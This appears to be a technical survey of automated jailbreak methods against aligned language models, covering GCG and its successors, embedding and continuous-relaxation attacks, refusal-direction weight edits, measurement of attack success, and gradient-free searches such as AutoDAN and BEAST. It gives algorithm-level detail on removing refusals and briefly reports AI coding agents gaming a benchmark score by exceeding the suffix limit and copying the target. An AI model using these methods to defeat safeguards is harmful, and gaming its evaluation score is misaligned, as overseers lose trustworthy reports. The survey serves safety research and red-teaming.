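# Adversarial prompt optimisation against aligned language models and its relation to changes in the weights

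## What does it mean to attack a model through its prompt or through its weights?

Adversarial prompt optimisation is the automatic search for input text that makes an aligned language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. "Aligned" here means that developers have given the model further training to help users and decline harmful requests. People first got round this training with prompts written by hand, known as jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then showed that an algorithm could find such prompts reliably. Its method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the request. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), early examples of altering an input to fool a model date from 1988, and the use of gradients to find such inputs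 dates from 2013, when two groups independently tried it on linear models and neural networks.

Changing a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, can also remove refusal, either through a little further training or through a direct edit. It is harder to tell whether this makes the model comply in the same way as an adversarial prompt does, and answering that question requires some vocabulary.

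### Inside a chat model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture, has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly adapted, the stream $h$ at position $i$ changes in layer $l$ as follows:

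$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(h_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde h_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A chat service puts the user's message into a chat template before passing it to the model. The template adds markers for the start and end of the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn and often a system prompt with the operator's instructions. An ordinary user controls only the message.

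Training on internet text leaves a model able to produce a lot of objectionable material. Safety training then adjusts the weights until the model refuses harmful requests, often with a stock phrase such as an apology. This makes the opening words of a refusal highly probable after harmful prompts but doesn't add a separate filter, so anything that shifts those probabilities far enough removes the refusal.

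### One loss with two arguments

Let $x$ be the whole prompt, template included, $\theta$ the weights, and $y^*$ the first $H$ tokens of a compliant answer. The attacker's aim is to make this loss small:

$$L(x,\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, y^*_{1:j-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a loss of 9.2 means the model would produce the compliant opening about once in ten thousand tries, and a loss of 0.7 means it would do so about half the time. Zou and colleagues wrote the loss as a function of the prompt alone, with the weights fixed. Adding the weights $\theta$ as a second argument lets the same loss describe attacks on the weights.

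The target is only an opening, typically a phrase that agrees to help and restates the request. Zou and colleagues chose not to target a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, so requiring a particular one is too strict. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. They advised against targeting just the first word, because a suffix could then produce that word while changing the subject to something harmless. They expected a model that had begun by agreeing to go on to answer the request. The loss is therefore a proxy, since a model can open with agreement and then give nothing useful. However, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that answers from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, turned toxic more often as the loss fell.

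A prompt attack holds the weights at their released value $\theta_0$ and searches over $x$. A weight attack holds a set of $N$ requests fixed and searches for a change $\Delta$ to the weights:

$$\min_{x} L(x,\theta_0) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \min_{\Delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} L(x_k,\theta_0+\Delta)$$

Some weight attacks never compute this loss. Abliteration, for example, edits the weights so that no layer can write along one direction in the residual stream, which requires neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers. The loss can still measure the edit's effect.

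### Where the two attacks differ

Weights are real numbers, so an attacker can adjust them all in small steps by gradient descent. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker who works through the prompt has to swap one token for another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps might help. There are also far too many possible prompts to try them all. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ values. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that, because nobody can search such a space exhaustively, the worst behaviour that testers find through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst that prompts could produce.

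The attacks also differ in how many inputs they affect. A suffix affects only the request that contains it, and the model is unchanged for the next user. A change to the weights applies to every answer, including answers to harmless questions, so researchers who edit weights also check whether the model has become worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker can also optimise one universal suffix over many requests at once. This resembles fine-tuning because it minimises an average loss over requests, but the suffix still has no effect on a prompt that lacks it.

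Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can see. In NIST's definitions, written for predictive systems, a black-box attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing about the model's internals, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, and gray-box attacks cover the range between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" more broadly, to mean full access to weights, activations and gradients together with the ability to fine-tune. This broader definition combines knowing a model's parameters with controlling them, which NIST treats separately. GCG needs the gradients of some model, which is white-box knowledge, but it produces plain text that anyone can paste into a chat window, possibly that of another company's model. A customer of a fine-tuning service, by contrast, changes weights without ever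 seeing them.

Casper and colleagues list the access that each kind of attack requires. An attacker who can only query the model can still use hand-written prompts, gradient-free searches and suffixes transferred from another model. A search guided by token probabilities needs some grey-box access. Gradient-based search, edits to activations and fine-tuning all need white-box access, or an arrangement in which the developer runs them for an outsider without releasing the parameters. In practice, weight attacks threaten models with open weights, models with fine-tuning services and models whose weights have leaked.

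### Between text and weights

Some attacks fall between changing the prompt and changing the weights. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can pass vectors that correspond to no token directly to the first layer. Schwinn and colleagues did this with the weights frozen. They appended a few free vectors to the embedded request, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to all of them together, moved each coordinate a fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeated. They put no limit on how far the vectors could move.

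On Llama 2, an attack on a single request produced the compliant opening after nine iterations on average, reportedly four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens. A single set of input vectors was also optimised on 130 requests, tested on the remaining three quarters of the dataset, and compared with a copy of the model fine-tuned to stop refusing. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 iterations. The vectors matched that after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90. The success measure was crude, since it only looked for refusal phrases in the answers, and an iteration does not take the same amount of work in both methods. Even so, the results suggest that much of the difficulty of prompt attacks comes from text being discrete, and that attacking a continuous input is about as easy as attacking the weights.

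Further in, an attacker can edit the residual stream while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues took a unit vector $\hat r$, the refusal direction, and removed its component from the stream at every layer and position: $h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h$. Everything in the stream got there because some matrix $W$ wrote it, so the same result follows from editing those matrices once:

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$$

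This change is mathematically equivalent to the activation edit when it is applied to the embedding matrices, the output matrices of every attention and MLP block, and any output biases. This particular activation attack and abliteration are therefore the same intervention.

| Attack | What changes | Search space | What it affects | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | tokens in $x$ | discrete | prompts that carry the text | queries; gradients for searches such as GCG |
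| Embedding | vectors entering the first layer | continuous | prompts that carry the vectors | a model they can run on raw vectors |
| Activation | the residual stream | continuous | every run with the edit switched on | a model whose internals they can edit |
| Weights | $\theta$ | continuous | every input | the weights, or a fine-tuning service |

Che and colleagues group the last three rows as tampering attacks. This grouping makes sense for describing who can carry out the attacks, but the embedding attack fits poorly when classifying them by mechanism, because it requires a tamperer's access but leaves every weight and layer unchanged.

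### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers, as scored by a judge. This definition leaves several choices open, including the judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with a grading prompt.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets per request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: averaging over attempts, counting a request as broken if any of $N$ attempts succeeds, and counting it as broken if any of several attack variants succeeds. Mixing them can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison on a Llama 2 model in which an attack that only varies the sampling settings scored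 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The sampling attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG was scored on a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98. In the paper's own experiment, asking a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, with no attack, gave a rate of 0.83, though some requests in that test set were mild enough that a model might reasonably answer them.

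The judge's mistakes are the other difficulty. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then with one answer per request the expected measurement is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system, so the measured rate is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other.

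Real judges err in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. The trained classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, all small chat models, mostly erred by missing harmful answers. They caught between 6% and 65% of them, and between 6% and 19% of the answers they flagged were harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse figures from 6,642 labelled answers produced under attack, with judges close to chance and the HarmBench classifier down to 45% accuracy in one setting. Annotators labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any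 judge gets right, so the figures describe hard cases, not a typical batch. The false alarms still matter, because an attack that generates thousands of answers and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect them.

Both the system prompt and the judge that scores the answers can affect a comparison of prompt attacks with weight attacks. A nonsense suffix and a fine-tuned model may produce differently worded answers, and the judge's error rate can differ between them. Arditi and colleagues measured a success rate of 22.6% for their weight edit on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. An attacker who holds the weights can delete the system prompt, while someone typing into a chat service cannot.

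### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

A claim that prompt attacks and weight attacks "work the same way" needs to specify whether they produce the same behaviour, disrupt the same internal process, or disrupt it at the same point. For example, covering a lamp with a cloth, flipping its switch and tripping the breaker all leave the room dark. Only the switch and the breaker stop the current, and they do so at different points in the circuit.

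The weakest claim is that attacking the prompt and attacking the weights change the model's outputs in the same way. If $x \oplus s$ is a request with a suffix, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta'$ the altered weights, the claim is that $p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x \oplus s)$ is close to $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ for every answer $y$, across many requests. Equal success rates do not establish this, since two attacks could each succeed on a different half of the test set. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers on each request would give better evidence. The comparison should include harmless requests, because the weight change affects those too. Even if the outputs matched, the model's internal computations could still differ.

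A stronger claim is that both attacks disable the same internal features. Testing it requires a feature that has been shown to control refusal. One candidate is the refusal direction studied by Arditi and colleagues. In 13 open chat models, removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers can measure whether each attack weakens the feature, but a drop alone is weak evidence because it might be a by-product of the model starting to comply. A better test is to restore the feature during the attack. If refusal returns, the attack depended on suppressing the feature; if the model still complies, the attack did something else as well. A correlation across models between resistance to prompt attacks and resistance to weight tampering is more indirect evidence, since thorough safety training might strengthen both for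 unrelated reasons.

The strongest claim is that the two attacks, though one begins in the text and the other in the parameters, then disable those features by the same causal path. Abliteration stops every layer from writing the refusal direction, whatever the prompt. A suffix leaves the layers unchanged and can influence later positions only through attention, so it might reduce the feature's input without altering the components that write it. Researchers can test whether the paths match by copying the activations of a single component, such as one attention head, from an attacked run into a normal one and seeing whether refusal breaks. Repeating this for each component and each attack gives two lists to compare. Researchers can also hold the listed components at their normal values during each attack, which should make both attacks fail if the path is shared.

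## How do gradients find an adversarial suffix?

A gradient measures how fast the loss changes when a number in the model's input changes slightly. Because tokens are discrete, GCG and most of its successors use the gradient only to choose which token replacements to try.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The use of gradients to choose text replacements predates aligned chat models. HotFlip, a 2017 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues, used gradients to estimate how each possible replacement in a text would change the loss. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues, used the same estimate to write prompts that draw out knowledge stored in a language model. It picks one position in the prompt, shortlists replacements for that position and tests them. Such searches had worked poorly against aligned models, and some researchers had reported that they could not produce reliable attacks this way.

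GCG's only change to AutoPrompt's search is to test replacements at every position of the suffix in the same step, instead of at one position. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods at roughly equal compute, with the same number of steps and the same number of tests per step. In their strictest experiment, the model had to output one exact string, so no judge was needed. With Vicuna 7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, GCG succeeded on 88% of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%. The gap was smaller when any reasonable attempt at the request counted as a success, with GCG at 99% and AutoPrompt at 95% on Vicuna, and 56% and 45% on Llama 2. GCG probably does better because AutoPrompt uses all of a step's tests on one position, even when no replacement there would help much.

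### One step of the algorithm

The attacker starts with a request, a compliant opening $y^*$ as the target, and a suffix of placeholder tokens. The weights stay fixed, so the loss $L(x)$ depends only on $x$.

To get a gradient for tokens, GCG treats each one as a one-hot vector. This is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix $W_E$ picks out that token's row, which is its embedding. Since this is ordinary multiplication, the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry of the list, including the zeros. If $v_t$ is the embedding at position $t$, the derivative for token $i$ is

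$$s_{t,i} = g_t \cdot W_E[i], \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_t}$$

A single forward and backward pass through the model gives $g_t$ for all positions at once. Multiplying by the embedding matrix then gives a score for every token at every position. With these scores, each step goes as follows:

1. At each suffix position, GCG shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative scores, which are those the gradient expects to lower the loss most.
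2. It draws a batch of candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix by one token, at a random position, with the new token chosen at random from that position's shortlist.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the exact loss.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is named for its procedure. It changes one coordinate (a position) at a time, using the gradient to choose which changes to test and greedily taking the best of them. In the basic algorithm, step 4 compares the candidates only with each other. If they are all worse than the current suffix, GCG still moves to the least bad one, so the loss can rise between iterations.

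Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, shortlists of 256, batches of 512 and 500 steps. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, each step calculates 640,000 scores, shortlists $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ swaps and tests 512 of them, each with its own forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the gradient takes less than 1% of the step's compute. The full run takes $512 \times 500 = 256{,}000$ candidate evaluations. Testing every single-token swap once would take about 640,000 evaluations, two and a half times as many.

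### Why the gradient only ranks candidates

The scores come from a linear approximation. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write out the Taylor expansion behind it. If $x^{t \to i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ swapped in at position $t$, then

$$L(x^{t\to i}) = L(x) + g_t \cdot (W_E[i] - v_t) + r$$

The term $g_t \cdot v_t$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so sorting tokens by $s_{t,i}$ gives the same order as sorting them by estimated loss. The estimate can be inaccurate because it omits the remainder $r$, which becomes negligible only when the new embedding is very close to the old one. The attacker can't choose how close they are, because both embeddings are rows of a fixed table.

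A toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a small model reads one editable word followed by "the sky is", and the aim is to make the next word "blue". Each word's embedding is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$, and the loss happens to be

$$L(a,b) = 0.2 + (a-1)^2 + b^2$$

The current word sits at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 1.2 and "blue" has a probability of $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%. The gradient there is $(-2, 0)$. There are three possible replacements:

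| Word | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1.5, 2.0) | −3.0 | −1.8 | 4.45 | 1% |
| lamp | (0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 55% |
| stone | (−0.6, 0.8) | +1.2 | 2.4 | 3.40 | 3% |

The linear estimate ranks "river" first, but "river" is the worst of the three choices. The estimate is wrong because "river" lies far from the current word, and the gradient at $(0,0)$ doesn't show how steeply the loss climbs as $b$ grows. Two of the estimated losses are negative, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability. With a shortlist of two, GCG would compute the exact losses for "river" and "lamp" and choose "lamp", but with a shortlist of one it would choose "river" and make the suffix worse.

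The estimate is about this unreliable in real models. Li and colleagues compared the predicted and actual orders of the shortlisted tokens over 640 samples and measured a coefficient of 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The gradient still carries some information. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on Llama 3 8B did consistently worse when they replaced the gradient's suggestions with random swaps. These results suggest that the gradient helps to discard most of the vocabulary but is nearly useless for ordering the remaining tokens, which is why GCG needs so many forward passes.

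### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, GCG sums the losses over several requests, each with its own target opening. It also sums their gradients, after scaling them to a common length limit so that no single request dominates the shortlist. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Once all 25 training requests are included, each candidate needs 25 forward passes, which brings the total to 12,800 per step.

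The same sum can include several models. Models that share a tokenizer have the same list of possible tokens, so their scores can be added entry by entry. Embedding attacks can't combine models this way because each model has its own embedding space. Zou and colleagues used the multi-model version to find suffixes that transfer to models they had no access to.

On Llama 2, a single GCG suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. GCG reached 56% when it optimised a separate suffix for each request. The universal search may have done better partly because it used more computation per step. It may also be that a suffix fitted to one request can make the exact target wording likely without making the model go on to comply, and that this is harder to do for 25 targets at once.

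### Saving forward passes

Li and colleagues' algorithm, also called Faster-GCG, keeps GCG's structure and changes how it chooses candidates. First, it penalises tokens that lie far from the current one, where the linear estimate is least reliable:

$$\hat s_{t,i} = s_{t,i} + \lambda \, \lVert W_E[i] - v_t \rVert$$

In the toy example, a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives "lamp" a score of −0.6 and "river" a score of −0.5, so "lamp" moves to the top. On real models, the penalty raised the agreement between predicted and actual order from 0.044 to 0.285. Faster-GCG also draws more often from the top of each shortlist, whereas GCG draws uniformly. Finally, it records every suffix it has tested so that it never tests one twice; about 6% of GCG's tests are repeats.

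On Llama 2 7B, with 64 candidates per step and 500 steps for both methods, Faster-GCG succeeded on 66.0% of requests and GCG on 58.2%. GCG needed 512 candidates per step to reach 65.5%, which took 49 minutes per request, compared with 7 minutes for Faster-GCG with 64. With 512 candidates, Faster-GCG reached 67.2%, only 1.7 points more than GCG. Faster-GCG therefore mostly saves computation, and it adds little for an attacker who can run the full search.

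The record of tested suffixes mattered more than one would expect from the 6% figure. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept the other two changes, the success rate fell to 42.2%, well below plain GCG's. The search probably kept drawing the same few favoured swaps and made no progress.

Across five models, at 64 candidates per step, Faster-GCG averaged 69.5% and GCG 65.8%. TAO, a 2026 variant of GCG, reached 66.7%. The paper's headline figure of 78.1% comes from a version with a suffix twice as long, placed before the request on some models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the better search. All these rates average the graded scores of two judge models and take the best of ten suffixes per request, so they can be fairly compared with each other but not with rates from a single attempt.

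### Changing what the search aims for

A better search doesn't help if the loss measures the wrong thing. Geisler and colleagues describe a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B, an open Google model, produce the compliant opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then continued harmlessly. They call such an objective inconsistent because a lower loss does not guarantee a stronger attack.

Their alternative aims at the harmfulness of the whole answer. If a judge gives answer $y$ a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, the attacker looks for the prompt that maximises the expected score over everything the model might answer:

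$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)]$$

The search can't compute this expectation exactly, so it estimates the gradient from a few answers with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - b_i)\, \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here $b_i$ is the average score of the other answers. The estimate favours changes to the prompt that make answers scoring above this average more likely and those scoring below it less likely. The old objective is a special case in which the fixed opening replaces the sampled answers and always scores 1.

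An aligned model refuses at the start of the search, so random answers would all score near zero. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four chosen answers: the usual compliant opening, one random answer, the greedy answer (the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable token), and the most probable harmful answer found so far. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's ordinary objective succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding a random answer and a longer opening gave 34%, including the harmful answer brought the rate to 56%, and including the greedy answer brought it to 73%.

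With the same HarmBench judge and 500 steps for each objective, the REINFORCE objective raised the success rate from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. Each REINFORCE step takes more compute than an ordinary GCG step, because it generates answers and then tests each candidate against several of them. To account for this, Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for up to 5,000 steps on 50 requests. On Llama 3 8B, the REINFORCE objective still had a higher success rate at most running times.

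In the GCG experiments, the judge model that scored the final answers had also guided the search, so some of the gain could come from answers that it wrongly counted as successes. The same paper provides a partial check by also applying the objective to the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, with a different, smaller HarmBench judge guiding the search. The success rate still rose on all five models, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. The two judges may make some of the same mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

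To find where the gain comes from, Geisler and colleagues also varied separately how GCG proposes swaps and how it chooses between them. Choosing among random swaps with the new objective beat standard GCG by a large margin. Proposing swaps with the old gradient and choosing with the new objective also worked well. The objective computed in the exact forward passes seems to matter more than the quality of the gradient.

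Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, keep a fixed target but reweight its tokens. If $L_j$ is the loss on the $j$-th target token, they replace the plain average with

$$L^e = \sum_j w_j L_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{L_j/\alpha}}{\sum_m e^{L_m/\alpha}}$$

Tokens to which the model still assigns a low probability get more weight. In practice these are mostly words that set the format of an answer, such as "sure" or "step", and they don't change with the request. A second term lowers the probability of the word "I", which appears in most refusals.

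On Llama 2, the method succeeded on 99.5% of 200 requests after an average of 41 steps. GCG succeeded on 66.0% and averaged 534 steps, counting failed runs as 1,000 steps, the maximum. But Wang and Qi also changed the target text to an automatically written opening that lays out the answer in steps, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new loss. Their experiment on extracting hidden system prompts compares the weighted and plain losses more cleanly. The extracted text overlapped with the real prompt by 92% with the weighted loss and 85% with the plain one, a much smaller difference. Other researchers aim at the model's internal activations instead of its words.

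### Where the tokens go

The algorithm doesn't require the optimised tokens to come last. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the tokens either before or after the request, on 100 requests and five open models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The prefix did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, by 60% to 45%, but the suffix did better on Mistral 7B, by 94% to 71%, and by smaller margins on Vicuna, Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model. Only suffix tokens can draw on the request through attention, because a model processes text from left to right, but this evidently doesn't determine which position works better.

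Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each optimised string in both positions and counted the attack as successful if either attempt worked. For prefixes on Vicuna, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99%. They conclude that testing a single position underestimates the risk. An attacker can try both positions, but a fair test of the effect of position would compare this result with two attempts in the same position.

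### Searching between the tokens

Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack was fast because it optimised free vectors, but those vectors aren't text. Continuous relaxation is meant to keep most of the speed and still produce tokens. It replaces the one-hot vector at each position with a mixture, such as 70% of one token and 30% of another. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, so the attacker can adjust the mixture weights at all positions at once by gradient descent, without needing hundreds of forward passes per step.

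The weights must stay positive and add up to 1. PGD takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest valid mixture. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies instead of subtracting. If $\tilde x_{t,i}$ is the weight of token $i$ at position $t$, $G_{t,i}$ the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and $\eta$ the step size, the update is

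$$\tilde x_{t,i} \leftarrow \frac{\tilde x_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta G_{t,i}}}{\sum_j \tilde x_{t,j}\, e^{-\eta G_{t,j}}}$$

Suppose three words start with equal weights, their derivatives are −1, 0 and 1, and $\eta = 1$. After one update the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No weight can become negative, and dividing by the total keeps the sum at 1.

Turning the final mixture into text is difficult because a mixture that works well may contain no single token that does. After each update, Biswas and colleagues take the token with the largest share of the mixture at every position, compute the loss of the resulting text and keep the best text so far. They also penalise the gap between the mixture and its rounded version. They prove that the basic update converges to a critical point for smooth models with small enough steps. The proof doesn't cover the version they run, which adds the Adam optimiser,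 and it applies only to the mixture, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the text.

In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) optimise 200 free vectors placed after the request, then prompt the same model to put those vectors into words. If the resulting text doesn't work as a suffix, its embeddings become the starting point for another round, up to 15 times. Successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average, at about 25 seconds each.

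LARGO's suffixes read like ordinary prose, which makes them harder to catch with filters that look for gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged 65 for successful LARGO suffixes on Llama 2 7B and about 3,250 for GCG's. On the same model and dataset, LARGO succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 39%; on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rates were 51% and 20%. Success was judged by checking responses for refusal phrases and topic keywords. Both methods used the same suffix length and number of iterations, but each LARGO iteration contains many gradient steps, so the comparison isn't at equal compute.

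### Algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) makes a broader comparison at equal compute, and AI agents designed its best algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, a library of 33 published attacks with their results and a script that scores new ones. The agent proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, ran it, read the result and tried again, for about 100 experiments. It designed search methods and did not write attack prompts itself.

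The task was to force a model to output ten random tokens, using a 15-token input. This task needs no judge, and tricks specific to refusal don't help with it. Each attack could use $10^{17}$ floating-point operations, enough for very roughly 300,000 forward passes on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is close to GCG's original budget. The researchers also tuned the settings of 25 published methods with a standard automatic tool, running 100 trials for each. The table gives average losses on new targets across five models, where lower is better.

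| Method | What distinguishes it | Published settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | the 2023 algorithm | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | alters the gradients inside the model | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO | scores swaps by their direction in embedding space | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| PGD | continuous relaxation | 4.44 | not reported |
| ADC | relaxation that gradually narrows to single tokens | 4.47 | 6.03 |
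| Faster-GCG | distance penalty | about 10.8 | not reported |
| REINFORCE-GCG | learns from scored answers | about 16.0 | not reported |
| Best agent-designed method | ADC combined with altered gradients | 1.85 | (the agent tuned it) |

With tuned settings, GCG performs as well as its best untuned successors, so some published improvements may be no larger than the gain from carefully tuning GCG. In 2023, Zou and colleagues could not extract a single exact string with the two relaxation methods they tried, but the relaxation methods PGD and ADC now match untuned GCG, which swaps tokens.

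The poor results for Faster-GCG and REINFORCE-GCG don't show that they are weak jailbreaks. *Claudini* replaced the harmfulness judge in REINFORCE-GCG, the method's main feature, with a count of matching tokens. Faster-GCG has no such component, and its result is harder to reconcile with the gains its own paper reports. *Claudini* cites the 2024 version of that paper, while the figures given earlier come from a revision that includes models from February 2026, so *Claudini* and the revision may have tested different algorithms.

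The agent's advantage over tuned methods, 1.85 against 2.51, should also be interpreted with some care, because the agent developed its algorithms on three models in turn, while the tuning tool used only one, and tuning made TAO and ADC worse on average. The agent's methods kept their lead over tuned I-GCG on two models that neither process had used. On Llama 2 7B, however, the agent's best method did worse than tuned GCG, with a loss of 4.49 against 3.05.

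The algorithms also worked on a more realistic task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as data. The target was a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist this. With equal compute, the best agent-designed methods made it output a fixed harmless word in all 50 tests, and the best tuned baseline did so in 82% of them. Agents also beat the published methods when the agents worked directly against an open model that screens messages for safety.

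Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as randomly replacing some tokens after a long stretch without improvement. An agent that started with only GCG and internet access reached a training loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Agents also gamed the score. In one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search over random seeds and start from the previous best suffix. This lowered the reported training loss but did not help on new targets. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that the input had room for the target itself, so it could start the search from a copy of the target.

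## How are adversarial prompts found without gradients?

GCG needs gradients, so whoever runs it must have the weights of some model. AutoDAN and BEAST use only the probabilities that the target model assigns to tokens, and attacks such as PAIR use only its replies, which any customer of a chat service can see. Without gradients to guide changes to the prompt, most of these methods use a language model to generate new text.

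### Evolving prompts and growing suffixes

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and builds the next generation by recombining and altering the better ones. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to whole prompts. (A gradient-based method by Zhu and colleagues has the same name.) It starts from a handwritten role-play jailbreak, which a language model rewords into many variants. A prompt's fitness is the log-probability of the compliant opening, so AutoDAN optimises the same objective as GCG.

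The algorithm works on words and sentences in turn. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smooths this with the word's previous score, and replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms. It then carries the fittest prompts over unchanged. It swaps sentences between the others, favouring fitter parents, and has the language model reword some of the results.

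On Llama 2 7B without a system prompt, AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of requests and GCG on 45.4%, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. AutoDAN took 715 seconds per request and GCG 922 on the same hardware, so avoiding gradients saved only about a fifth of the time. The handwritten prompt that AutoDAN starts from succeeded on 2.3% of requests by itself, and a plain genetic algorithm without it succeeded on 27.3%. Adding the handwritten prompt to the genetic algorithm raised this to 41.5%, adding rewording by a language model raised it to 56.2%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 60.8%. Most of the improvement over the plain genetic algorithm came from the handwritten prompt and the rewording.

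*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, which writes a suffix from left to right. BEAST keeps a set of $k$ partial suffixes, called a beam. At each step it samples $k$ next tokens for each partial suffix from the target model's predictions, computes the loss for all $k^2$ extended suffixes, and keeps the best $k$. With $k = 15$ and 40 tokens, this takes just under 9,000 loss evaluations, compared with 256,000 in GCG's original settings. A larger $k$ makes the attack stronger but slower. It also makes the text less readable, because the search includes less likely tokens.

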